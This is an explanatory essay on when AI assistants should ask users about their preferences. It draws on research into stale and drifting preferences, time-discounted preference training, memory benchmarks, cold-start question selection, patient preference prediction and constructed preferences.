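| 6 months | 77% | 2.34 |
| 12 months | 64% | 3.59 |

If asking a question counts as a loss of 1 and the new answer is certain to be right, asking again just to get one booking right first becomes worthwhile early in the third month, when the expected loss from not asking rises above 1.

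Asking again is worthwhile sooner if the assistant will use the new answer more than once. For a traveller who books a flight every month, the combined burden of questions and mistakes is lowest when the assistant asks every second month. It averages 0.75 a month, compared with 1 for asking every month and 0.82 for asking every third month. The assistant should therefore replace an answer that is exactly two months old if it has more bookings to make, but not for one booking alone.

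The result depends heavily on how fast the preference changes. If the chance of switching each month is 1 per cent instead of 5, a stored answer is good enough for a single booking for about eleven months. A preference for vegetarian food may last for decades, while an interest in hotels near a conference ends with the conference. An assistant that asks about everything on the same schedule will ask about some things far too often and others not often enough.

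The older a stored answer is, the more the assistant should trust a new one that contradicts it. Suppose the stored answer is "cheap", the traveller now says "direct", and new answers are right 90 per cent of the time. If "cheap" was certainly right a month ago, it is still the better guess, with a 68 per cent chance of being right, because the traveller is more likely to have answered wrongly than to have changed their mind. If "cheap" was certainly right a year ago, "direct" is the better guess, with an 83 per cent chance.

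When preferences change, asking about each one as it comes up can become better than asking about them all at the start, which reverses the earlier comparison. In that example, there were 20 preferences, each with a 50 per cent chance of mattering. A form covering all of them took 20 units of effort, and asking about each one as it came up took 30. Suppose the form's answers are six months old when the assistant uses them. About ten of the preferences will matter, each stored answer has a 23.4 per cent chance of being wrong, and a mistake is as bad as 10 units of effort. Mistakes then add 10 × 0.234 × 10, or about 23 units, so the form's total rises to about 43. Asking later still takes 30. The two approaches break even when the answers are just over two months old.

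This comparison of the two plans assumes that the user has not answered anything yet. If the user filled in the form six months ago, they have already made that effort. Interrupting them mid-task has a loss of 3, while relying on the old answer has an expected loss of only 2.3, so the assistant should not interrupt. Asking again before the trip has a loss of 1 per question. Each answer has a 50 per cent chance of mattering, so it reduces the expected loss by 1.17, just enough to justify asking. A short check before each trip can therefore be better than either trusting the old form or interrupting later.

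### Old comparisons in training data

Developers have a similar problem when they train a model on comparisons that people made over several years. Standard methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), give old and new comparisons equal weight. If people's preferences have changed, the old comparisons contradict the new ones. Son and colleagues point out that these methods treat the contradiction as random error.

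These methods usually assume that the probability of someone preferring reply a to reply a′ is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)),

where x is the request, r is how much people value a reply to it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Son and colleagues let the value depend on time as well, so r(x, a) becomes r(x, a, t). The aim is to train a model that suits people's preferences at the present time, T.

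NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO) trains on all the comparisons but multiplies each one's contribution to the training loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is when someone made the comparison and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the latest comparisons have a weight of 1, those made 14 steps earlier about 0.49, and those made 50 steps earlier about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

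A low γ removes the influence of outdated comparisons but also wastes old ones that are still right. Son and colleagues suggest setting γ = 1 − √(B/(d·T)), where B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences over T steps and d is the number of parameters describing them. The method should therefore forget faster when preferences change more. For a simple class of models, they prove that if B is fixed, the loss from imperfect learning is at most proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods that can rely on fixed preferences need only four times as much, because their bound is proportional to n^(−1/2). The theory also assumes that the developer knows B.

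They then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on data with three kinds of simulated drift:

- In a set of questions about global issues, they gradually changed the answers from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for standard methods.
- In a set of general requests, one automatic scoring model chose the preferred replies up to a certain date, and another chose them afterwards.
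- In a set of requests that could lead to harmful replies, the scoring changed from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO was over 10 points more accurate than DPO.

In the two sets with automatic scoring, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points when a sudden, recent change had reversed most of the comparisons. Standard methods did badly there because nearly all their data showed the old preferences. On the global questions, adding the date of each comparison to the prompt made little difference to DPO. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO did as well as DPO, so the discounting did no visible harm.

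The method can handle the kind of drift the researchers built in, but the tests didn't measure how much drift real training data contains. In the tests on general requests, DPO did about as well as NS-DPO when the two scoring models disagreed on no more than 70 per cent of the comparisons. Real preferences may rarely reverse on that scale. In the helpfulness and safety tests, the researchers also set γ using the date of the change, which a developer with real data wouldn't know.

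NS-DPO reduces the weight of all old comparisons at the same rate, although some preferences change faster than others. People's taste in jokes may change within a year, but they will still want arithmetic to be correct. Asking about every preference on the same schedule has the same weakness.

### How much people's preferences change

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured how real people's preferences changed. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, rating 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named something new they intended to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. After those two weeks, they said whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

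The researchers analysed 470 experiences that had happened or were under way. They counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved far enough. The result depends on how far is enough:

| Smallest change that counts | Share of experiences that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 70% |
| 2 points | 46% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 7% |

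Li and colleagues use the three-point threshold, which gives 17.5 per cent. After these experiences, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, which is about 8 per cent of all the ratings in the analysis. A 5 per cent monthly chance of change is therefore not absurd, at least for preferences that a recent experience might affect. Other preferences probably change more slowly.

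Some of the change in ratings is probably noise, because people don't always give the same rating twice. Postponed and cancelled plans could have shown how much ratings change when the experience doesn't happen, but the researchers left them out of the calculation. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87 per cent reported working in data annotation or AI training.

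Jiang and colleagues used people's behaviour, not their statements, to track 1,554 interests over 30 days, such as one user's interest in one category of social media post. About 77 per cent were reinforced by repeated activity, 13 per cent faded, 8 per cent were emerging, and 1 per cent were short bursts. An assistant that deleted every preference after a month would therefore discard many that were still valid.

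These figures measure attention, which can fade while the preference remains. Someone who stops looking at posts about hiking may still like hiking but have hurt an ankle or had a busy month. The "users" were also synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's history from the pool. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from drawing on different people's activity at different times.

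### Whether assistants notice that a preference has changed

Li and colleagues used their survey results to build HorizonBench, which tests whether an assistant can notice a change in preference that the user never states. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be comforted with stories. After a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, the owner prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, the owner asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model must choose among five replies in different styles. One of the wrong replies tells a story, which fits the owner's old preference.

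The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 per cent of the time. Average accuracy was 25.1 per cent when the preference had changed and 27.9 per cent when it hadn't. Accuracy was low in both cases, so changes in preference explain only a small part of the models' errors.

Li and colleagues also report that all 25 models chose the outdated preference too often. It made up 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers on average, when an even spread over the four wrong options would give 25 per cent. But the excess comes mostly from the questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models that wrote the test's conversations and questions. The outdated preference made up 38.2 per cent of wrong answers on o3's questions, but 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on the other two sets, which contain about three-quarters of the questions.

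A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that models miss changes. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers varied what two newer models could read:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| The relevant conversations, with one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

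The models did better when they were told what had changed. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the right passage wasn't their main problem. The notes made the results worse, even though the models had instructions to record any preference that had changed and why.

People can often work out how a life event has changed someone's preference. In a check on 60 questions, three people read the user's side of the conversation about the event and tried to pick the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended one 87 per cent of the time. But they had an easier task than the models, because they were told which preference to consider and what it had been before.

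Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52 per cent to between 40 and 43 when it read only ten messages selected by a search method or by recency. Search methods look for messages that resemble the question. A message about a new job doesn't resemble a question about how to phrase advice, so a standard keyword search found life events like this slightly less often than random selection would have.

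This differs from many other memory tests. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them and found that in 47 to 66 per cent of all cases, the system failed to retrieve the evidence and then answered wrongly. Better search would help in those cases because the answer is in the records. In HorizonBench, the new preference may not appear anywhere, and the model has to infer it from the event.

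**Expired interests.** Jiang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of change, in which a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, had ended. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a written profile that it updated as it read the user's history, still relied on the outdated interest in 25.7 per cent of cases. With Mem0, a commercial memory product that stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest to the question, GPT-5.5 did so in 51.4 per cent. Agents that searched the raw records did so in 37 to 40 per cent.

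A model that keeps rewriting a profile can delete what no longer applies. Mem0 can retrieve the old cruise plans after the cruise is over because they are about the right subject. An assistant could avoid some of these mistakes by storing an end date with each temporary preference, but this wouldn't help with unexpected changes.

In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, for 56 simulated users. Users' preferences changed between some tasks, and the agent could learn about a change only from new conversations and records of what the user had browsed or bought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3 per cent of tasks when it could read the full history and 45.4 per cent when it had to rely on a memory that it managed itself.

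A perfectly up-to-date memory of users' preferences would have prevented only some of the agents' mistakes. When the researchers told the agents exactly what each user wanted, the Claude models still averaged only 51.2 per cent, compared with 46.0 per cent on ordinary personalized tasks. The agents often chose popular or highly rated options instead of ones that suited the user.

**Recording preference changes.** Most memory systems store facts such as "likes quick solo workouts" and "joined a hiking group" separately. *TRANSMEM* (2026) presents a system that also stores a record of each change, with the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. When a message is about a familiar topic but mentions new people, things or activities, the system sets it aside as a possible sign of change. Once it has enough of these messages, a language model compares them with the stored facts to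 determine whether the user's preferences have changed. To answer a question, the system retrieves relevant facts and follows links from them to any related changes.

On an earlier version of the PersonaMem test, the system scored 69.3 per cent with the larger of two language models, compared with 64.4 for the best alternative, and this 4.8-point lead was its largest. The system helped most with applying preferences to new situations and did little for direct questions about the user's latest preference. On those questions, with the longer histories and the larger model, it scored 69.2 per cent, compared with 70.5 for a rival system, Zep. A record of how a preference changed seems to help a model apply it, but the system can detect the change only after the user says something that reveals it.

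### Changes that leave no trace

Better memory can reduce the need to ask when a user has stated a change or acted on it repeatedly. It helps less when the only clue is an event. In HorizonBench, the test's designers decided how each event affected the user, so there is a right answer to infer. But in their survey of real people, more than four in five planned experiences did not change preferences by the main measure, even though people had picked the preferences most likely to be affected. An assistant that assumed a change after every such experience would usually be wrong.

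An event can still be a good reason to ask. Suppose an assistant learns that the traveller has a new job, and that this has a 17.5 per cent chance of changing several travel preferences. If at least one of those changes would lead to a mistake with a loss of 10, the expected loss is at least 1.75. If asking "Has the new job changed how you like to travel?" carries a loss of 1, the question is worth asking, and the assistant doesn't need to guess which preferences have changed. The survey covered planned experiences in general, so the real probability for a new job could be higher or lower.

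Some changes in what people want never appear in an assistant's records. A traveller whose back has started to hurt may now want an aisle seat, but if they haven't booked a flight or mentioned the pain since it began, no memory system can retrieve the new preference. The assistant can only trust the old answer less as it ages, and check with the traveller when the expected loss from relying on it becomes large enough.

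An assistant with a good record of a user's past preferences can still fail to check whether they apply now, because models often don't look for information they lack. Chen and colleagues included tasks in which the agent had to notice that something was missing and then ask the user or search for it. The Claude models averaged 27.4 per cent on these tasks, compared with 46.0 per cent on the ordinary ones.

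Acting on a stale preference can also make it look current. Suppose the assistant books the cheapest flight every month because the traveller said in January that they preferred it, and the traveller puts up with this. By July, the records will include six more cheap flights. These are weak evidence, since the traveller didn't choose them. If the assistant counts them as fresh choices, it will become more confident in the old preference even though that preference is becoming less likely to be right. The assistant should instead measure a preference's age from the last time the traveller stated it or made the choice themselves.

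## Inferring one person's preferences from other people's

When someone first uses an assistant, it has no records of them, which researchers call a cold start. The assistant can ask questions, and its information about other people can help it learn more from each answer.

An assistant can infer one person's preferences from other people's because preferences are correlated. If travellers who want the cheapest flight usually also want a cheap hotel, a new user who picks the cheapest flight probably wants a cheap hotel too. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of someone visiting an unfamiliar city, where most visitors prefer either museums and historical sites or restaurants and cafes. The user may not know which group they belong to, but they can choose between one museum and one cafe, and the assistant can infer much of what else they would like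 from that choice.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

In Park and colleagues' model, a request leaves n yes-or-no features open. Each user belongs to one of two groups, such as budget and luxury travellers, which start out with opposite preferences on every feature. Each of a user's preferences then flips with probability p, independently of the others, so a budget traveller may still splurge on one or two activities.

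The assistant knows p and the sizes of the groups, but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about k features and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

U = n − k − B,

where B is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs as much as a wrong guess. The assistant can't ask about the group directly, because the group may have no clear name or the user may not want to reveal something like their finances.

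Suppose there are 10 features and each preference has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. If the groups are equally large and the assistant asks nothing, each guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right, so expected utility is 5. If it asks one question, any other preference matches the answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the nine remaining guesses give an expected utility of 9 × 0.82 = 7.38. A second question leaves only eight guesses and makes them no more accurate on average, so expected utility falls to 8 × 0.82 = 6.56. Accuracy improves if the two answers point to the same group, but this gain is cancelled by the cases where they point to different groups and the assistant has to guess at random.

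If 90 per cent of users belong to one group, the assistant can guess the majority's taste on every feature and be right 82 per cent of the time, for an expected utility of 8.2. Even an unusual answer to one question would give it no reason to change its other guesses, because the user is equally likely to be a majority user with one odd preference or a typical minority user. Asking the question therefore lowers expected utility to 7.38.

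But the average hides a large difference between the groups. Without a question, majority users get 9 and minority users get 1. Since an unusual answer leaves the assistant evenly torn, it could also follow the answer without lowering the average any further:

| What the assistant does | Majority users | Minority users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the majority's taste | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Makes half its guesses for each group | 5 | 5 | 5 |
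| Asks one question and follows the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

Asking the question leaves each majority user 1.62 worse off and each minority user 6.38 better off. The average falls because majority users outnumber minority users nine to one. The assistant's beliefs are accurate in this example, so better calibration wouldn't help the minority.

Asking is more worthwhile when the assistant can use the answers for more guesses. With the same 90 per cent majority, asking two questions is better than asking none once there are more than 30 features, but asking only one never is. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would therefore ask nothing, which is the problem Boutilier identified in 2002. If p is close to 50 per cent, knowing a user's group does little to predict their preferences, and questions are not worth asking.

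Guessing the majority's taste also makes results more alike. If someone asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree, the image generator has to choose the kind of tree and the robot's colour. Park and colleagues point out that the results will be most uniform in the details users leave out.

### Giving more weight to users who do badly

A developer who cares about the minority can use a different measure from the average. Park and colleagues use

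W = (1 / (1 − γ)) · average of U^(1 − γ),

where γ measures aversion to inequality. When γ is 0, W is the ordinary average. A higher γ gives more weight to users with low utility, and as γ grows without limit, only the worst-off users matter. At γ = 1, the formula's limit ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's utilities.

Even that much aversion can reverse the decision about whether to ask. Using γ = 1 with the group averages in the table amounts to comparing geometric means, which are 7.22 for guessing the majority's taste and 7.38 for asking one question. This is a simplification, because Park and colleagues apply the measure to each user's actual result, so bad luck within a group counts too.

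In the model, the best number of questions rises and then falls as γ increases. With two equal groups, 25 features and a 10 per cent chance of flipping, the assistant should ask four questions when γ is 2, six when γ is 5, and only two when γ is 10. The variety of its outputs, measured by entropy, also rises and then falls, from 1.23 bits to 2.42 and then to 1.50.

The rise occurs because more answers make the assistant less likely to put a user in the wrong group. The fall occurs because the model subtracts the burden of questions from each user's utility. If the assistant asks about all 25 features, it makes no mistakes, but every user's utility is 25 − 25 = 0, the same as if it had guessed every feature wrong.

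An assistant that is extremely averse to inequality tries only to make utilities of zero as rare as possible. If it asks nothing, it gives everyone the same output, and only users whose preferences are exactly the opposite get zero. If it asks one question, it has two possible outputs, each with its own exact opposite, so two combinations of preferences get zero. Each further question doubles that number. Its best plan is therefore to ask nothing and mix the two groups' tastes in its output so that hardly anyone disagrees with every guess.

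This result depends on a question lowering utility as much as a wrong guess. Park and colleagues also used real data, 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to identify each person's two favourite kinds, and a question lowered utility by only 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four for the ordinary average, nine when γ was 5, and all ten when γ was 10. It did not fall again, because asking about everything left each person with a utility of 7 instead of 0.

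The sushi result is the better guide for an assistant whose questions take a few seconds to answer. But both versions assume that questions are equally burdensome for everyone, which Park and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of real users.

### Choosing questions for a new user

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use correlations between preferences to decide what to ask. They point out that an assistant can face a cold start even with a long-standing user, if a new task involves preferences that have never come up. Their example is a user with a headache. A pregnant woman should avoid ibuprofen, while a marathon runner may want it for fast relief before a race. The pregnant woman may not know that ibuprofen is a risk, so she wouldn't think to mention her pregnancy.

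A task like this can involve 20 to 30 preferences, such as how much clinical detail to give or how reassuring to be, but each user cares about only two to four of them. Their system, PEP (Preference Elicitation with Priors), looks for those few in two stages:

- Before it meets the user, it learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences go together. It summarizes each person with a short list of numbers, z, that predicts all of their preferences.
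- With a new user, it starts from what is typical and asks one question at a time. After each answer, it updates its belief about z with Bayes' rule, P(z | all answers) ∝ P(new answer | z) · P(z | earlier answers). This changes its predictions for the preferences it hasn't asked about.

PEP usually picks the question with the highest expected information gain about z, or the one whose answer it predicts with the least certainty. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the reply.

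Bose and colleagues tested PEP with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. They compared it with a language model trained to ask questions through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. That model received a reward only for the final reply, so it got no direct feedback on which questions had helped. In the table, 0 is the score of a reply written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, and 100 is the score of one written with the complete profile.

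| Method | Questions | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of other people | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| PEP | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

PEP scored 80.8 per cent, compared with 68.5 for reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues summarize the reduction in interactions as three- to fivefold, but it varied widely. To match PEP, the reinforcement-learning model needed about 2.5 times as many questions in maths and 7 times as many in medicine. On the social and common-sense problems, it did worse with 15 questions than PEP did with one.

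One reason is that PEP adapted its questions to users' answers. When two users answered the same question differently, its next question differed 39 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 28 per cent for reinforcement learning. In one example, two users asked why someone might walk to work. PEP's first question to both was whether they wanted a conversational tone. Its next question was about humour for the user who said yes, and about formal definitions for the user who said no. It found all three preferences that mattered to each user. The reinforcement learning model gave both users the same five questions and found one of these preferences for the first user and none for the second.

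PEP looks less impressive when compared with assuming that everyone has average preferences. That assumption scored 75.5 per cent without any questions, and beat reinforcement learning on three of the four kinds of problem. PEP's five questions added about five points. Most of the improvement came from knowing which preferences go together. Without this knowledge, asking questions barely improved on the average profile. Choosing questions adaptively mattered less, since PEP needed only about one more question to do as well when it chose them at random.

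A five-point gain may be too small to justify asking a typical user five questions. But these scores are averages, which can hide a few users who gain a great deal from being asked, as in the two-group model. PEP also chose from a fixed list of preferences and received clear ratings, so real conversations would be harder. Bose and colleagues warn that correlations learned from a population may also carry social biases.

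### When a correct guess may not be enough

If an assistant could predict a user's choice as reliably as the user could state it, the user's answer would be worth nothing under the value-of-information rule. Some people would still argue, for several reasons, that the assistant should ask.

One reason to ask people what they want is that they are entitled to run their own affairs. Even if an assistant correctly infers what someone would have chosen, that person hasn't made the choice. But legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that people often prefer to leave a decision to someone else. Making them decide anyway overrides what they want, so it can itself be paternalistic.

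Sunstein compares active choosing, in which people make an explicit choice, with default rules, which settle what happens if they do nothing. Which is better depends largely on how burdensome it is to decide and how much harm mistakes do. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?*, Sunstein (2014) favours defaults in complex, unfamiliar areas and sees a stronger case for active choosing when people understand the area well and their situations differ. In *Deciding by Default*, Sunstein adds that defaults can promote autonomy by leaving people time for other choices. Institutions can increasingly personalize defaults, which avoids some of the problems of treating everyone alike.

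An assistant's guess can work as a personalized default. For example, it can hold the cheap flight and tell the user, "I've assumed you don't mind a layover." The user then keeps control without having to answer, but would lose the choice if the assistant bought a non-refundable ticket without mentioning the assumption. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, cites differences in what consumers care about as a reason to insist on a high degree of freedom of choice, even when AI helps people choose.

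The burden of decisions and the harm from errors don't include any value that people place on choosing for themselves, but an assistant can add it. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the user wants the cheap flight, so a perfect answer is worth 0.5, and a question imposes a burden of 1. It should ask if this user values making the choice at more than 0.5. Someone who dislikes making decisions would give it a negative value. How much a person wants to be asked is therefore another preference, and the assistant can find it out once instead of assuming that everyone feels the same.

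An assistant needs the user's permission for some actions, such as spending their money or sending a message in their name. Even an accurate prediction that the user would agree is not permission. Similarly, someone who borrows a neighbour's car without asking doesn't have permission, even if they correctly believe the neighbour wouldn't mind.

The need for consent is a stronger reason to ask than the value of choosing, because better predictions don't weaken it. But people can give consent in advance and in general terms. A user who says "book anything under £200" has agreed to bookings that depend on the assistant's guesses. The assistant then has to ask again only before doing something the permission doesn't cover.

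Inference can also reveal things the user chose not to mention. In Park and colleagues' model, the assistant asks about individual activities so users don't have to state their budget, but it still works out which group they belong to. Someone might be happy to say they prefer a cheap restaurant but object if an assistant concludes they are short of money and remembers it.

Asking isn't always more private than inferring, though. "Are you pregnant?" is more intrusive than "Is there any reason you might need to avoid some painkillers?", and general safety advice may make both questions unnecessary. Privacy is therefore more a reason to limit what the assistant infers and stores, and to let users see and correct it, than a general reason to ask.

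### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot answer

Medicine has a long-running debate about inferring what patients want when they can no longer be asked. If a patient loses the capacity to make decisions, for example because of a coma, a surrogate, often a relative, usually decides for them. Many legal systems instruct the surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

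Surrogates often guess wrongly what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin. The median agreement between patients and surrogates was 71 per cent in the studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*.

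Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule used no information about the individual, but it was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same situations. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these situations were easier to judge.

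More recently, Starke, Schopp and colleagues trained three machine-learning models on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). The best model was 70.6 per cent accurate, and all three predicted better than people's partners did.

Overall accuracy can be high even if the predictions are wrong for nearly everyone with a minority preference. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates for 200 patients predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. They were right 96 per cent of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who didn't want it. When the choice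 was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, they identified only 2 of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure.

A predictor that relies on population averages could repeat this pattern. It might satisfy more patients overall while overriding the wishes of those whose religion or experience leads them to want something unusual.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient, such as health records, emails, social media posts, and answers to questions about values. The paper describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might indicate that most women like her would refuse it, but her own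 writing might give a personalized predictor evidence that she would want it.

The proposal is partly a response to critics who argue that decisions should reflect a patient's own values and reasons, not their demographic group. Some of these critics add that a machine can't appreciate anyone's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates don't have to appreciate a patient's reasons either. If a patient recently told a relative what they wanted, the relative can pass it on without understanding why.

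Another objection, from Mainz, is that patients may care how others predict their wishes. Someone might not want a model to infer their views on dying from old social media posts, even if it inferred them correctly. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people decide which data it may use. They add that it could run on a local computer to protect privacy. This answers the objection for people who decide in advance. For those who never did, Earp and colleagues list several options, including a relative's consent, using only public information, and not using the predictor at all, but don't choose between them.

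Families may also feel pressure to accept a machine's estimate. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but surrogates wanted to control how it was used. They also worried that it might be biased against minority groups or used as an excuse to deny expensive care. Patients may see the family's role differently. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

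Nobody had fully tested the proposed language-model version by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They take encouragement from a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85 per cent is relative to people's own consistency, so it can't be compared directly with surrogates' accuracy. If people repeat 80 per cent of their own answers, a simulation that does 85 per cent as well is right 68 per cent of the time, about as often as a surrogate.

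The case for predicting a patient's wishes also doesn't apply to someone who can still answer. Surrogates and predictors are used when nobody can ask the patient any more, but an assistant booking a flight can usually ask the user. Earp and colleagues themselves want people to decide, while they still can, whether and how a predictor should be used on their behalf.

They also welcome a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that combines the two approaches. The predictor would draft an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes about future treatment, and the person would then correct and approve it. Many people never write a directive, and correcting a draft is easier than starting from a blank form. But people may approve the draft without reading it closely, much as participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked recommendations less carefully after the assistant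 had asked what they wanted.

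## When the user has no settled preference to report

People can correct a draft of their wishes only if they know what they want. Nearly all the methods described so far assume that they do. A value-of-information calculation treats the user's answer as evidence about θ, which stands for what the user wants. The answer may be wrong, and θ may change over time, but the calculation assumes that θ has a definite value at any moment. The assistance game also assumes that the person knows θ from the start.

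Many travellers couldn't say what an hour of travel time is worth to them. They may have no figure in mind until someone asks, and their answer may then depend on the question.

One objection to assistance games is that people don't have a single θ. They have clear preferences within several partial models of the world, each of which works in familiar situations. A person wants more money when thinking about bills and wants to be liked when thinking about friends. Preferences that cover every situation, including those where money and friendship conflict, don't exist until some process builds them from the partial ones.

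Suppose an AI asks a person what they want, and they say "money" and confirm it. An AI that assumes the person knows their own preferences would accept this answer and try to make them as rich as possible. An AI that assumes the person only partly understands their preferences would test the answer with cases they may not have considered, such as being rich but despised, with nothing to buy. Assuming that people know their preferences does little harm when someone is choosing between two flights on a familiar route, but it becomes dangerous when an assistant pursues a stated goal far outside the situations the person had in mind.

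### Different questions, different preferences

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments which suggest that people often construct preferences while answering. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, participants considered two bets with chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

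Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and participants split about evenly when choosing between them. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the second, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the first. An assistant that asked "Which do you want?" would therefore often reach the opposite conclusion from one that asked "What is each worth to you?"

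One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, these reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

The effect also occurs without gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A traveller might likewise say that a direct flight is worth £60 extra, then choose one that costs £90 more than a flight with a stop when shown both.

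Economists tried to eliminate the reversals, for example by raising the stakes. Two teams finally succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent, but someone who books two trips a year gets little practice. Slovic's conclusion also applies mainly to choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar. A lifelong vegetarian, for example, already has a preference when an airline asks about meals.

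Telling people what they prefer can also affect their choices. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked people 14 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their moral values. Participants told by a supposed AI that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with a higher life expectancy when deciding who should receive a kidney. An assistant that says "You usually prefer cheap flights, so shall I book this one?" may have a similar effect.

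### Whether people give the same answer twice

If people construct some answers on the spot, they should sometimes answer the same question differently. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs came up in every session, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and their characteristics.

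The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Stability was the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched their more common answer, so it could not fall below 50 per cent. Average stability was at least 99 per cent on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent on the three that divided people. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

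Given how much individuals varied, a person asked twice about a divisive pair would give different answers roughly one time in five. Someone whose answers are right 90 per cent of the time would change their answer about as often, so the reliability assumed in the flight examples is realistic for hard questions. But a person who keeps changing their answer may not have a right answer to give.

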